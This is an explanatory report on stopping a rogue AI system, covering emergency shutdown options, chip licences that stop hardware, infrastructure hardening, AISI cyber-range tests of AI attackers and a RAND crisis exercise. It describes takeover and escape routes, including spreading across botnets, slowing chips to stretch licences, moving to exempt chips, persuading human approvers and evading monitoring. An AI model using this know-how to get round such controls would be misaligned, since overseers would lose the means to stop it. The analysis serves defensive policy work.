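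Governments could try to attack the copies or cut the connections between them once the emergency has begun. Alternatively, manufacturers could build AI chips that stop by themselves unless somebody keeps renewing their permission to run.

### What an emergency shutdown requires

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists what authorities would need to shut down a rogue AI system quickly. They would have to find the hardware it runs on, for example by tracing its internet addresses. This may be easy if the system occupies a few data centres, but finding all of it could be practically impossible if it has spread across home computers or a botnet (a network of hijacked machines).

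Authorities would also need ways to slow the AI system's spread. Cloud companies, online financial services and freelancing websites could check that their customers are real people, which would make it harder for an AI system to rent computers or hire help. Security teams could look for software weaknesses before an AI system exploits them, and publicity campaigns could ask people not to cooperate with it. Stock markets, power grids and supply chains could also have circuit breakers, because an AI system could start failures there that continue without it.

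Some tools for cutting off an agent's resources already exist. Axios describes a Salesforce product that blocks the credentials an agent needs, for a single session or a whole company account. This suits a business whose own agent misbehaves, but the business cannot cancel credentials the agent has stolen from someone else.

Barnett and colleagues suggest research into using electromagnetic weapons, cyber weapons and shutdowns of parts of the electricity grid against a system that has spread beyond data centres. They say it is unclear whether any of these would work.

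### Electromagnetic pulse

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025, RAND PE-A4361-1) examines three last-resort measures that might reach the whole world and that the United States could conceivably take alone at short notice. Vermeer assumes that officials already know that an AI system poses an imminent, catastrophic threat and has spread worldwide or soon will.

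The most destructive of these measures is to detonate nuclear warheads high above the ground. Each explosion would produce an intense electromagnetic pulse, which creates high voltages in wires and can damage the electronics attached to them. At a peak field of 50,000 volts per metre, a one-centimetre antenna would pick up

50,000 V/m × 0.01 m = 500 V,

which could be enough to destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal siding weakens the field about tenfold, which would leave 50 volts. Large computing facilities may be particularly well shielded. Power lines are more exposed, because long wires pick up more energy, so the pulse might do more damage to the grid than to the AI system's computers.

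The area is another problem. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce a field of more than 75% of the peak over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions. A tenth of the world's land would take about

(0.10 × 150 million km²) ÷ 100,000 km² = 150.

Larger warheads would hardly help, because the field levels off near its peak. Explosions at greater heights would reach more land, but with a weaker pulse. The explosions would also have to be spaced out so that the atmosphere could recover between them, and nobody knows how long that takes.

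An electromagnetic pulse attack could cripple the power, communications and computers that people would need to keep fighting, while the AI system might recover from backups or use shielded robots. Other nuclear powers would probably mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate. No one can know how a pulse would affect real buildings and equipment without setting one off. Vermeer thinks officials would do better to cut the power where the AI system is running, if they know where that is.

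### Shutting down the internet

An internet shutdown is meant to stop an AI system from copying itself and to stop existing copies from coordinating. Vermeer considers three ways to shut down the internet.

| Method | How it would work | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw routes | The largest network companies stop announcing which addresses they can reach, so data no longer finds its way | The companies are spread across many countries, and monitoring systems may reverse the change automatically |
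| Disable domain names | The organisations that run the 13 root servers stop helping computers turn website names into numerical addresses | Other servers keep copies for about a day, and an AI system can use the numerical addresses directly |
| Disconnect equipment | Workers unplug or destroy exchange points and undersea cables | There are more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 active or planned cables, as well as satellites and private links |

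Disabling domain names looks politically easiest, because nine of the twelve organisations that run the root servers have their headquarters in the United States and the others are in allied countries. But it would inconvenience people far more than a capable AI system, because people use names to avoid remembering long strings of numbers, which software can easily store.

Physical disconnection is harder to evade. Undersea cables carry over 99% of internet traffic between continents, and disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic. Disconnecting everything would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and the remaining links could still carry some messages.

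Any of these methods could interrupt payments, emergency services and the control systems of factories and utilities. None would remove the AI system from the computers it already occupied. People would have to track down the remaining copies without the internet, which would be much harder if they had never practised.

### Using other AI systems

The remaining measure in Vermeer's paper is to release other AI software against the rogue system. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power that the rogue system needs. "Hunter/killer AI" would search for copies of the rogue system and delete them.

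Both would have to break into computers and survive counterattacks. Digital vermin would also need to change their own code fast enough to keep up with a possibly much more capable opponent. An off switch would let people remove the vermin afterwards, but the rogue system might find the switch and use it first. Without a switch, the vermin could keep clogging computers around the world after the emergency.

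Hunter/killer AI involves a similar trade-off. If people restrict it enough to stay in control, it may be too weak to defeat the rogue system, but if they give it the same freedom, they may lose control of it too. Its main advantage would be access to whole data centres, while the rogue system might have only the computers it could steal. This advantage could be large, but nobody knows whether it would be enough.

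Vermeer rates AI tools as more likely to work than the other measures, but very speculative. He also suggests combining all three, for example by using AI tools first, then restricting the internet, and using the pulse last. The order matters because the measures can interfere with each other. A program that hunts over the internet cannot reach new targets once the internet is down, and a pulse could destroy the data centres it runs on.

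The paper concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable. This judgement comes from a desk study that ran no tests and gave no probabilities of success. The study covers only what one country could do without preparation, so it is fairly strong evidence against planning to improvise but much weaker evidence against measures that many countries set up beforehand.

### Chips that stop without a licence

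*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, recommends putting a security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module could stop a chip from working unless the chip had an up-to-date licence, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. The main purpose was to enforce export controls, but the same mechanism could cut off a rogue AI system's computing power.

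This design is fail-closed, meaning a chip stops when its permission runs out. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) explains that an ordinary off signal would be less reliable because nobody can be sure of reaching a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded from radio signals and disconnected from the internet. If the chip needs regular permission to continue, whoever is hiding it has to make contact to keep it running.

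Petrie's design spreads thousands of small "security blocks" across each chip. Each block works as follows:

1. It generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to the licensing authority.
2. The authority uses a secret key to sign a licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance of operations.
4. Every operation uses up some of the allowance. When it reaches zero, the block stops the part of the chip it controls.

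An owner cannot reuse an old licence, because the random number changes each time. Taking the chip apart does not reveal the authority's secret key, because the chip stores only a public key for checking signatures. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. The blocks would take up little room. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would add 400 million transistors, or 0.5%, to a chip such as Nvidia's H100, which has 80 billion.

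Petrie presents a design and analyzes possible attacks on it, but does not report the results of attacks on a finished chip. A hidden flaw could let an attacker get past every block of the same type at once (a common-cause failure). Petrie therefore recommends combining blocks that use different kinds of cryptography with some that use none.

### The state of the hardware in 2026

CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate security, so even if they had started at once, they might not have finished before 2028. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues gave hardware-enabled controls their lowest readiness rating, meaning that no working prototypes existed. They gave their highest rating to simpler methods, such as tracking chip shipments and inspecting data centres. Axios reported in September 2026 that existing technology still needed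 hardening and that countries would have to coordinate to get it into all advanced chips.

A quicker option would be to add licences to existing chips by updating their firmware, the built-in software that controls each chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes this as possible but very unlikely to withstand an attack by a state. Security cameras and other ways of revealing tampering could help if inspectors could enter the building.

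The US Congress is closer to requiring a way to locate chips than a way to shut them down. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. Within a year of becoming law, the bill would require exported chips to have a mechanism for checking whether someone had illegally diverted them. The mechanism could be as simple as periodic inspections, and the quoted requirement does not cover chips that stay in the United States.

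The industry disagrees about whether location tracking is practical. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "potentially infeasible", but one of the bill's sponsors says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could meet them. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders had agreed by early December to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill. The defence bill had not yet become law.

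Existing chips would also remain in use for years. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that the proportion of secure chips will rise as companies replace old ones. Petrie cites research that found the total computing power of Nvidia chips was doubling every ten months. If that growth continued and every new chip needed a licence from now on, today's chips would provide half of the total after ten months and about 8% after three years. An AI system able to run on today's chips could still use them.

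### How long chips would keep running

Suppose licences last T days and owners renew them every R days. If renewals stop, each chip has between T − R and T days left. For example, if owners renew seven-day licences every day, every chip would run for at least six more days and stop within seven.

This calculation holds only if the licence counts clock time. Petrie's blocks count operations, so an allowance that lasts T days at full speed would last T/u days on a chip running at a fraction u of full speed. At a tenth of full speed, a week's allowance would last 70 days. The AI system would get no more computing in total, but it could keep running slowly while it waited for people to restore the licences.

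The right licence length depends on two other quantities. Let W be the number of days before the AI system does irreversible damage, and D the longest interruption to licensing that essential services have to survive. The chips must stop before W but keep running for at least D, so

D + R ≤ T ≤ W.

No licence length works if D + R is greater than W. The table assumes daily renewal, an example interruption of two weeks, and a W of eight days, which is how long the July attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI lasted.

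| Licence length | All chips stop within | Longest interruption that every chip survives | Stops an eight-day attack? | Survives a two-week interruption? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 day | None | Yes | No |
| 7 days | 7 days | 6 days | Yes | No |
| 15 days | 15 days | 14 days | No | Yes |
| 30 days | 30 days | 29 days | No | Yes |

These figures are for a favourable case, in which renewals stop on the first day of the attack. If the authority takes a week to notice the danger, even a one-day licence only just stops the attack in time.

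### If the licensing authority collapses

Licences would work unusually well in a world without a government, because the chips would stop without anybody giving an order. But the chips would also stop if the government had collapsed for reasons unrelated to AI. Within T days, a hospital would lose the chips it used to read scans, and a grid operator would lose those it used to decide how much electricity each power station should produce. Both might already be struggling with the effects of the collapse.

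A power cut could make this happen much sooner. In Petrie's design, each block's allowance starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on. If the power failed and the hospital's generator took a minute to start, the chips would come back on without permission to run, unless batteries had kept them on. If the licensing authority had lost power too, and the grid operator needed licensed chips to restore the grid, each would be waiting for the other.

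For a broken connection, Petrie proposes licences that last several days, satellite links, and hand-carried storage devices. These work only if somebody is still issuing licences. If an attacker or a disaster destroyed every copy of the secret keys, the chips would never run again, so Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places.

Sharing authority among several organisations would make a collapse less likely to stop the chips. It would also make a deliberate shutdown harder. Suppose that there are n keyholders and that any k of them can issue a licence together. Licensing stops when

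n − k + 1

keyholders refuse to sign or disappear. If there are five keyholders and any one can sign, the system survives the loss of four, but all five have to agree to stop a rogue AI, and a thief needs to steal only one key. If all five have to sign, any one of them can stop the AI system, but losing any one stops the hospital's chips as well. Requiring three of the five is a compromise. No choice of numbers solves the basic problem, which is that a chip cannot tell whether a keyholder has refused or died.

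Exempting essential services would give the AI system somewhere to keep running. If 5% of a million chips had year-long licences, 50,000 would keep running after the rest had stopped, and a system that could hack a hospital would try to move to those chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) mentions that chips could slow down instead of stopping when their licences expire. That might let a hospital do its most urgent work, but a million chips running at 5% of their normal speed would together do as much computing as the 50,000 exempt ones.

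It would be safer if essential services could manage without licensed chips. A grid operator could keep an older dispatch program on ordinary processors and retain staff who know how to use it. This would be less efficient, but it would allow short licences without endangering patients whenever the licensing authority failed.

### When stopping the computers is too late

Even a perfect off switch stops only what the computers are still doing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes stopping a component from stopping the process it belongs to. For example, if an AI system had already given criminals a way to break into water companies, they could still use it after every AI chip had stopped. Other software might also act on false information the system had left behind.

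People may also be unwilling to use the switch if they have no other way to do the system's work. The paper recommends independent backup systems, staff who keep the necessary skills, and practice in switching over. More copies of the dangerous system would not count as a backup, since they would make the system harder to stop.

Detection is a further weakness. According to Axios, Anthropic tested its monitoring in ten trials on 40 simulated attacks, as part of its work on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The monitoring caught only eight of the attacks every time and never caught 20 others. Automatic limits can help because they do not always require people to understand what has gone wrong. A licence can run out even if nobody has noticed the AI system, but while everything appears normal, the authority would keep renewing the rogue system's licences along with everyone else's.

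### Which measures are worth preparing

The table gives judgements on whether each measure could work without a functioning state and how much harm it would do if the alarm were false.

| Measure | Does it need a working state? | Harm from a false alarm | Worth preparing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | Yes, one with nuclear weapons | Wrecked power grids and possibly nuclear war | No |
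| Shutdown of internet routes or names | In practice, yes; companies run the systems but would struggle to act together | Severe, though mostly reversible | Yes, for short and limited shutdowns |
| Destruction of cables and exchange points | Yes, in many countries | Severe and slow to repair | No |
| Digital vermin | No | Clogged computers worldwide, perhaps permanently | No, unless people can reliably remove them |
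| Hunter/killer AI | No | A second AI system out of control | Only for use on networks whose owners agree |
| Chip licences | Only to get them installed and renewed | Lost AI services until renewals resume | Yes, if essential services have alternatives |

An electromagnetic pulse attack is the clearest case of a shutdown method that does too much harm. If it did half as much damage as the catastrophe and worked one time in five, the shutdown threshold from the previous section would be 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 250%, so even certainty about the danger would not justify it.

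The AI tools pose a different sort of risk because releasing them doesn't require a government. A company or a few frightened programmers could do it after a false alarm, and nobody would have the authority to stop them.

Chip licences are the only measure in the table that could stop computers without anyone having to make a decision during the crisis. They would do little good until most of the world's AI computing power depended on them, and they should not be used in essential services that have no alternative to AI chips. A hospital could check whether it has an alternative before the new hardware arrives by switching off its current AI chips for a week while help is still available.

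## Security tests of hardened infrastructure

Chip licences and other off switches act on the computers that run an AI system, while hardening protects the things the system might attack, such as power stations, water companies and military networks. Their owners can start hardening them without knowing which AI system will attack, where it will run, or whether anyone will have the authority to stop it.

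Security normally depends on a rough idea of what attackers can do. A bank needs a safe that takes longer to break open than the police take to arrive. Nobody can say how long a safe would delay a superintelligent AI, so some researchers want to base security on limits that apply to every attacker, however intelligent.

### Limits that apply to every attacker

The clearest example is the one-time pad, a method of encryption that is more than a century old. The sender writes the message M as a string of 0s and 1s and generates an equally long string of random digits, which is the key. Wherever the key has a 1, the sender flips the matching digit of the message. The result is the coded message C. For any message of that length, exactly one key would have produced C, and every key was equally likely. Apart from the length, C therefore tells an eavesdropper nothing about the message:

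P(M | C) = P(M).

A more intelligent eavesdropper learns no more, because C contains no information about the message's content. The proof assumes that the key is truly random, that nobody has stolen a copy, and that the sender never uses it twice. The two sides must also exchange keys in advance that are as long as all their future messages combined, so few people use the method.

Everyday encryption reuses short keys and relies on limits to computing. Erasing one binary digit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. If a computer erases one digit for every key it tries, then even at three degrees above absolute zero, trying all 2^256 values of a 256-bit key would take about 3 × 10^54 joules, more than the Sun gives off in 10^20 years.

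That calculation rules out only attacks by trial and error. Nobody has proved that everyday encryption can't be broken in a cleverer way. Computer scientists have good reasons to doubt that it can, but many of them also relied on the exponential-time hypothesis until OpenAI announced a refutation in October 2026. Such unproven beliefs are least reliable against an attacker who is better at mathematics than anyone who has studied the problem.

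### The RAND framework

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater summarise a framework they published at RAND in 2025. They describe defences in terms that security engineers already use. Primitives are building blocks that rest on physics or mathematics, such as the one-time pad. Protocols set out how the blocks work together, and practices keep the protocols usable in real life. A threat model specifies exactly what the attacker can do.

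Vermeer and Heitzenrater give an example in which two people, Alice and Bob, exchange a message that an AI called AIvan wants to read. As the researchers assume a more capable AIvan, the defenders add layers of protection. They take their keys offline, block radio signals with metal shielding, and switch to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. By the end, AIvan may have discovered new physics, and the defenders use a one-time pad. The layers are meant to make every remaining route to the message take more time, computing power or energy, and carry a higher risk of detection, but Vermeer and Heitzenrater do not claim that they make the message perfectly safe. They present the idea as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

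The example is unusually easy because a message has only two legitimate users and can be delayed. A power grid has to run every second, and thousands of employees and contractors have access to parts of it.

Those employees are the obvious route for an attacker who can't beat the mathematics. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion may fail and may expose the attacker, and that defenders can require several people to approve an action or to combine their parts of a secret. Suppose an action needs three approvals, and an AI system can persuade each person 20% of the time, independently of the others. One attempt then succeeds 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. If nobody reports failed attempts, the AI system can try 100 such groups and has a 55% chance of success. Suppose instead that everyone who resists has an even chance of reporting the attempt, and that the first report puts an end to the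 campaign. An attempt leads to a report 78.4% of the time, so the AI system's chance of ever succeeding is only

0.008 ÷ (0.008 + 0.784) ≈ 1%.

Without any reporting, a fourth approver would lower the 55% only to about 15%. Making reporting easy and free of blame may therefore be more useful than adding signatures. But the calculation does not hold if one forged order from a shared boss convinces all three people at once (a common-cause failure).

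There is little direct evidence on how well people resist persuasion by an AI. More than a decade ago, Yudkowsky played an AI system trying to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it, and he often succeeded, but not always. These results fit the claim that persuasion is uncertain, but they give little reason to rely on a lone gatekeeper, and a superintelligence might be more persuasive than Yudkowsky.

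### What the main measures guarantee

Hardware can enforce cryptographic authorisation. For example, a delivery drone could contain a circuit that withholds power from its motors until it receives a digitally signed permission. The signing works as it does for chip licences. If the signature method is sound and the secret key stays offline, an AI system that took over every computer in the building still could not forge a permission.

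The signature does not guarantee that the signer understood the request. If an AI system controls their screen, they may see a harmless request while their key approves a dangerous one. A separate display on the signing device would help the signer see the real request, but not judge whether it is wise. Somebody could also wire a bypass around the circuit.

Manual control gives a simpler guarantee. Gruetzemacher recommends human-operated shutdown for energy systems, and the idea suits waterworks too. Software can't turn a valve that has no motor, or make a pump deliver more of a chemical than its size allows. The weak point is again the operator. An AI system might phone the night shift in the manager's voice, or falsify readings until the staff decide to turn the valve themselves. Mechanical gauges beside the valve would let them check the readings independently. The main drawback is staffing,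 because a utility that runs dozens of remote sites from one control room may have nobody nearby to send.

An isolated network has no internet connection, but data still gets in on memory sticks, engineers' laptops and software updates. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site although they had no internet connection. Some operators use a one-way link, with a light source at one end of a fibre and only a sensor at the other. Outsiders can then read the plant's instruments but can't send commands back through the link.

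Defenders can also restrict how fast data leaves. Over a link of 1,000 bits per second, stealing a one-terabyte AI model would take about 250 years. The same link could leak a 256-bit key in about a quarter of a second, so the limit does almost nothing to protect small secrets. Isolation also slows updates, so a plant that is hard to reach may still have flaws that others fixed years ago.

Verified software comes with a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, whose developers finished the main proof in 2009. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of code and took around 20 person-years. In 2015 DARPA, the US military's research agency, gave professional hackers access to one part of the computer system on an unmanned helicopter that used seL4. In six weeks, they failed to reach the flight controls. This was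 a good result against human attackers, but the test is rather old as evidence of what an AI system might do.

A proof rules out whole classes of mistakes, including ones nobody has thought of, as long as the hardware behaves as the proof assumes. But if a pump controller's specification requires it to obey the chief engineer's account, a controller proven to meet that specification will obey whoever steals the account. Even so, recent AI progress helps verification more than any other measure. AI makes machine-checked proofs easier to produce, which lowers their cost, the old objection to using them.

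### AI attackers on simulated networks

AISI runs the most informative public tests of AI attackers, on cyber ranges of increasing difficulty. Its early ranges were small, undefended company networks where the model started with a foothold, and no model completed even those until April 2026. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports on Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on an industrial control system. GPT-5.5 and Mythos at first got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so those results revealed little about how well the control system could protect itself. A newer version of Mythos Preview later completed the range in some attempts, according to AISI.

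AISI made its next range, Zero Energy, much harder, without the weak route that builders had planted in earlier ranges for models to find. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The work took five months. AISI expected the range to stay difficult for some time, but two OpenAI models solved it the first time AISI used it.

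| Range | Model | Attempts solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (small, weakly defended) | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not given | Not given |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Not given | Not given |
| Cooling Tower (industrial control) | GPT-5.5 | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | Not given | Not given |
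| Zero Energy (hardened) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes out of twelve are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, which would still worry a defender. AISI also saw the models form and test hypotheses and build their own tools, which it had not seen on its ranges before.

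Several conditions favoured the models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, so the results do not describe the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists others. The range had automatic defences but no security team watching and responding. A setup mistake gave the models more internal access than AISI intended, so they started roughly where an attacker would be after getting past the outer defences, though without any passwords. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which left less to search but also fewer ways in. But the models had no internet access, and AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

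The result is strong evidence that standard good practice does not keep the best models out of an unmonitored network. It is much weaker evidence about the RAND framework, because the simulated office network had no hand-operated valves, no hardware that requires a signature, and no employees to persuade. Most importantly, AISI could not measure whether good defences force an attacker to do things that defenders would detect, because nobody was monitoring the network. The next version will test breaking in separately from moving around inside the network. Adding a competent team of defenders would be even more useful.

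Results on real products are more mixed. The security company Irregular tested whether models could find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model's success rate on hard challenges was 39%, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any challenge in the top "Elite" class. This limit may not last. In November 2025 AISI estimated that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, the next models substantially exceeded even the faster estimate.

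### The PHP emergency

AI can also find flaws for the people who repair them. This happened on a very large scale in October 2026 with PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, traces the problem to 2024, when researchers found several bugs that looked worrying but impossible to exploit, and nobody fixed them. In 2026 another team, Calif, used AI to show that attackers could exploit two flaws that had been in PHP for more than a decade. The PHP Foundation explains in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) that, under the right conditions, someone without an account could run their own code on a server.

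The researchers privately warned PHP's maintainers, who spent months getting fixes to the largest web hosts before telling the public. The maintainers had to bring the public release forward to 21 October after identifiers for the flaws leaked. EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026) reports that consensus decision-making and a shortage of specialists had delayed work on one flaw for months.

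*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that AI had found the flaws before attackers did. That may well be true, but attackers had caught up by the time most people could install a fix. Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the fix was released, and *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports mass activity soon after the release. Whittaker thinks that the first attackers either stole the details or found the flaws independently. There was no early wave of successful break-ins, partly because the flaws were hard to exploit and partly because the big hosting companies had already fixed their servers.

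Smaller operators were in a worse position. They spent release day finding out whether they used PHP, where to get the new version and how to tell if the update had worked, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Arghire's *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes fixes released four weeks later for seven more critical flaws, one of which remained from an incomplete October repair.

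### Whether repair keeps up with attack

AI has made finding flaws much faster for both attackers and defenders, but defenders also have to check each report, write a fix that breaks nothing else, and persuade thousands of strangers to install it. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) explains that a small group of volunteers and contractors reads every report and tries to reproduce the problem before reaching a verdict. *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team* (Barron, 2026) attributes an influx of reports to AI tools. A team that can check 40 reports a week but receives 50 falls ten further behind every week, even if every report is correct.

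Publishing a fix also helps attackers, because they can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Suppose that every ten days half of the remaining vulnerable servers install the fix. If attackers need 30 days to develop a working attack, 12.5% of the servers are still exposed when they finish. If AI helps them do it in one day, 93% are exposed. To bring that back down to 12.5%, half of the remaining servers would have to install the fix every eight hours. These figures help explain the NCSC's response to Zero Energy. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC told organisations to put fewer systems on the internet and patch within hours.

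The NCSC's statements over the autumn of 2026 record how the race was going:

| Date | Repairs | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September | Software makers were issuing patches at record rates | No comparable rise |
| 3 November | The maintainers of the Linux operating system's core had fixed over 1,000 flaws in a month | No matching rise yet, but the NCSC feared an "unprecedented" one |
| 24 November | No new figure | "A marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September |

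*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) is the source of the September account and also reports a warning from the NCSC's Dave Chismon that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers. An attacker loses very little if its AI agent crashes a victim's server, but a hospital has an emergency if its own agent crashes one of its servers. The November entries are from *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) and *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

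The recent attacks exploited only familiar weaknesses, but cheap models let the attackers do so faster and in more places. Defenders therefore seem to be ahead at finding flaws in major software but behind at getting basic protection to everyone who needs it. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, a report by the American cybersecurity agency CISA on a mock attack against an infrastructure operator, blames manufacturers for part of this. CISA considers it unreasonable to expect every operator to have sophisticated defensive skills, so it says products should arrive without default passwords and with stronger login checks already switched on.

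More automation could shorten the delay. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends AI systems that constantly look for weaknesses and repair them before attackers arrive. This is probably the best option available against criminals, but it is flawed as a defense against loss of control, because the system with permission to rewrite a power company's software might be the one that people have lost control of. Proofs help here too, because a small trusted program could check each AI-written repair against its specification.

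### Blocking a takeover at the point of harm

People could contain a dangerous AI system where it runs, or make sure it fails wherever it tries to do damage. *Option control* describes the ideal version of the second approach, in which an AI system has no option with a non-trivial chance of leading to takeover. Its motives would then no longer affect the risk of takeover. Many people assume this is impossible with superintelligence, and their strongest argument would be that only another superintelligent agent could stop the first.

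A sympathetic critic of the RAND framework thinks the approach is worth trying because it would work no matter who built or released the AI system. Alignment and laboratory security protect people only from AI built by developers who use them, and a careless or malicious person with a copy of a powerful model can remove both protections. Hardened infrastructure would also protect against that person, and against a company or government that used obedient AI to seize power.

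The same critic doubts that the defences RAND names are good enough, since people of ordinary intelligence have already defeated several of them. There is also far too much to protect. Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, food, water and self-driving cars could all be used to do mass harm, and an AI system might invent weapons that no existing defence covers. If there are 50 independent routes to a catastrophe and each defence holds 99% of the time, the chance that all of them hold is only about 60%. Vermeer and Heitzenrater could answer that an attacker can't try all 50 routes if its first failed attempt exposes it, but this is true only if somebody is watching and somebody can respond.

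The critic also doubts that there would be enough time. Vermeer and Heitzenrater expect engineers to reassess their defences repeatedly, which could take years, and a sudden jump in capability would not allow that. This objection is convincing for software that needs constant repair, but less convincing for measures such as leaving out a motor or using a one-way fibre, which need no reassessment when the attacker becomes cleverer.

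Hardening therefore seems unlikely to block every route to takeover, but it could plausibly close the easiest ones and leave an AI system with plans that take longer and involve more people. It could begin with data centres, networks, robots, factories and power, which Gruetzemacher lists as what a rogue system needs to survive.

The measures also differ in how well they would survive the loss of a working government or a software industry. New software flaws stay open once nobody is left to write patches, while a manual valve keeps working as long as someone nearby knows how to use it.

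### What hardening is worth without a catastrophe

Ordinary crime already justifies much of this work. The NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years, and NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving old weaknesses in place. Suppose a water company could cut the yearly chance of a $50 million criminal attack from 3% to 1% by spending $2 million a year on hardening. It would avoid an average of $1 million a year in losses from crime, so only the other $1 million would be a bet on unlikely, extreme scenarios.

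The share of the benefit that comes in ordinary years varies by measure. Patching software promptly, improving logins and connecting fewer systems to the internet probably pay for themselves even without a catastrophe. Manual controls also help in storms and software failures, though a company has to keep paying people who rarely use them. One-time pads and rooms shielded against radio signals would do little for a town's waterworks in a normal year, so the case for them there rests almost entirely on rare catastrophes.

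## Crisis exercises and emergency plans

Most of the measures described so far still need people to make decisions in an emergency. Someone has to pull the breaker, stop signing chip licences or send a worker to close a valve. In a crisis exercise, participants are given an invented emergency and say what they would do. In the simplest kind, a tabletop exercise, they sit in one room and talk while a facilitator tells them how the crisis develops.

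Crisis exercises can reveal confusion over roles, missing information and slow decisions, but they can't show whether a technical measure works. If a player orders a data centre to shut down, the facilitator decides whether the shutdown succeeds, so the result depends on what the facilitator believes about data centres.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency, held over two months starting in spring 2025. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, a group of top officials who advise the president in a crisis. The facilitator played the national security adviser. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. RAND set the story 12 to 18 months in the future and told players to assume that technology and politics had otherwise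 changed little.

In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that no one controls. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories. They have not communicated with anyone, and their motives are unknown.

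| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior US officials | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |

Two-thirds of the 50 players were analysts, and the fourth run was the only one in which every player had government experience. RAND also adjusted the scenario slightly between the four runs.

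### Responding without knowing the attacker

In every run, the players' response depended on who they thought was behind the attack. The last column of the table is a judgement about what could go wrong if they guessed incorrectly.

| Suspected attacker | Response that players favoured | Danger if the suspicion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and mobilise to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | War with a country whose help the United States needs |
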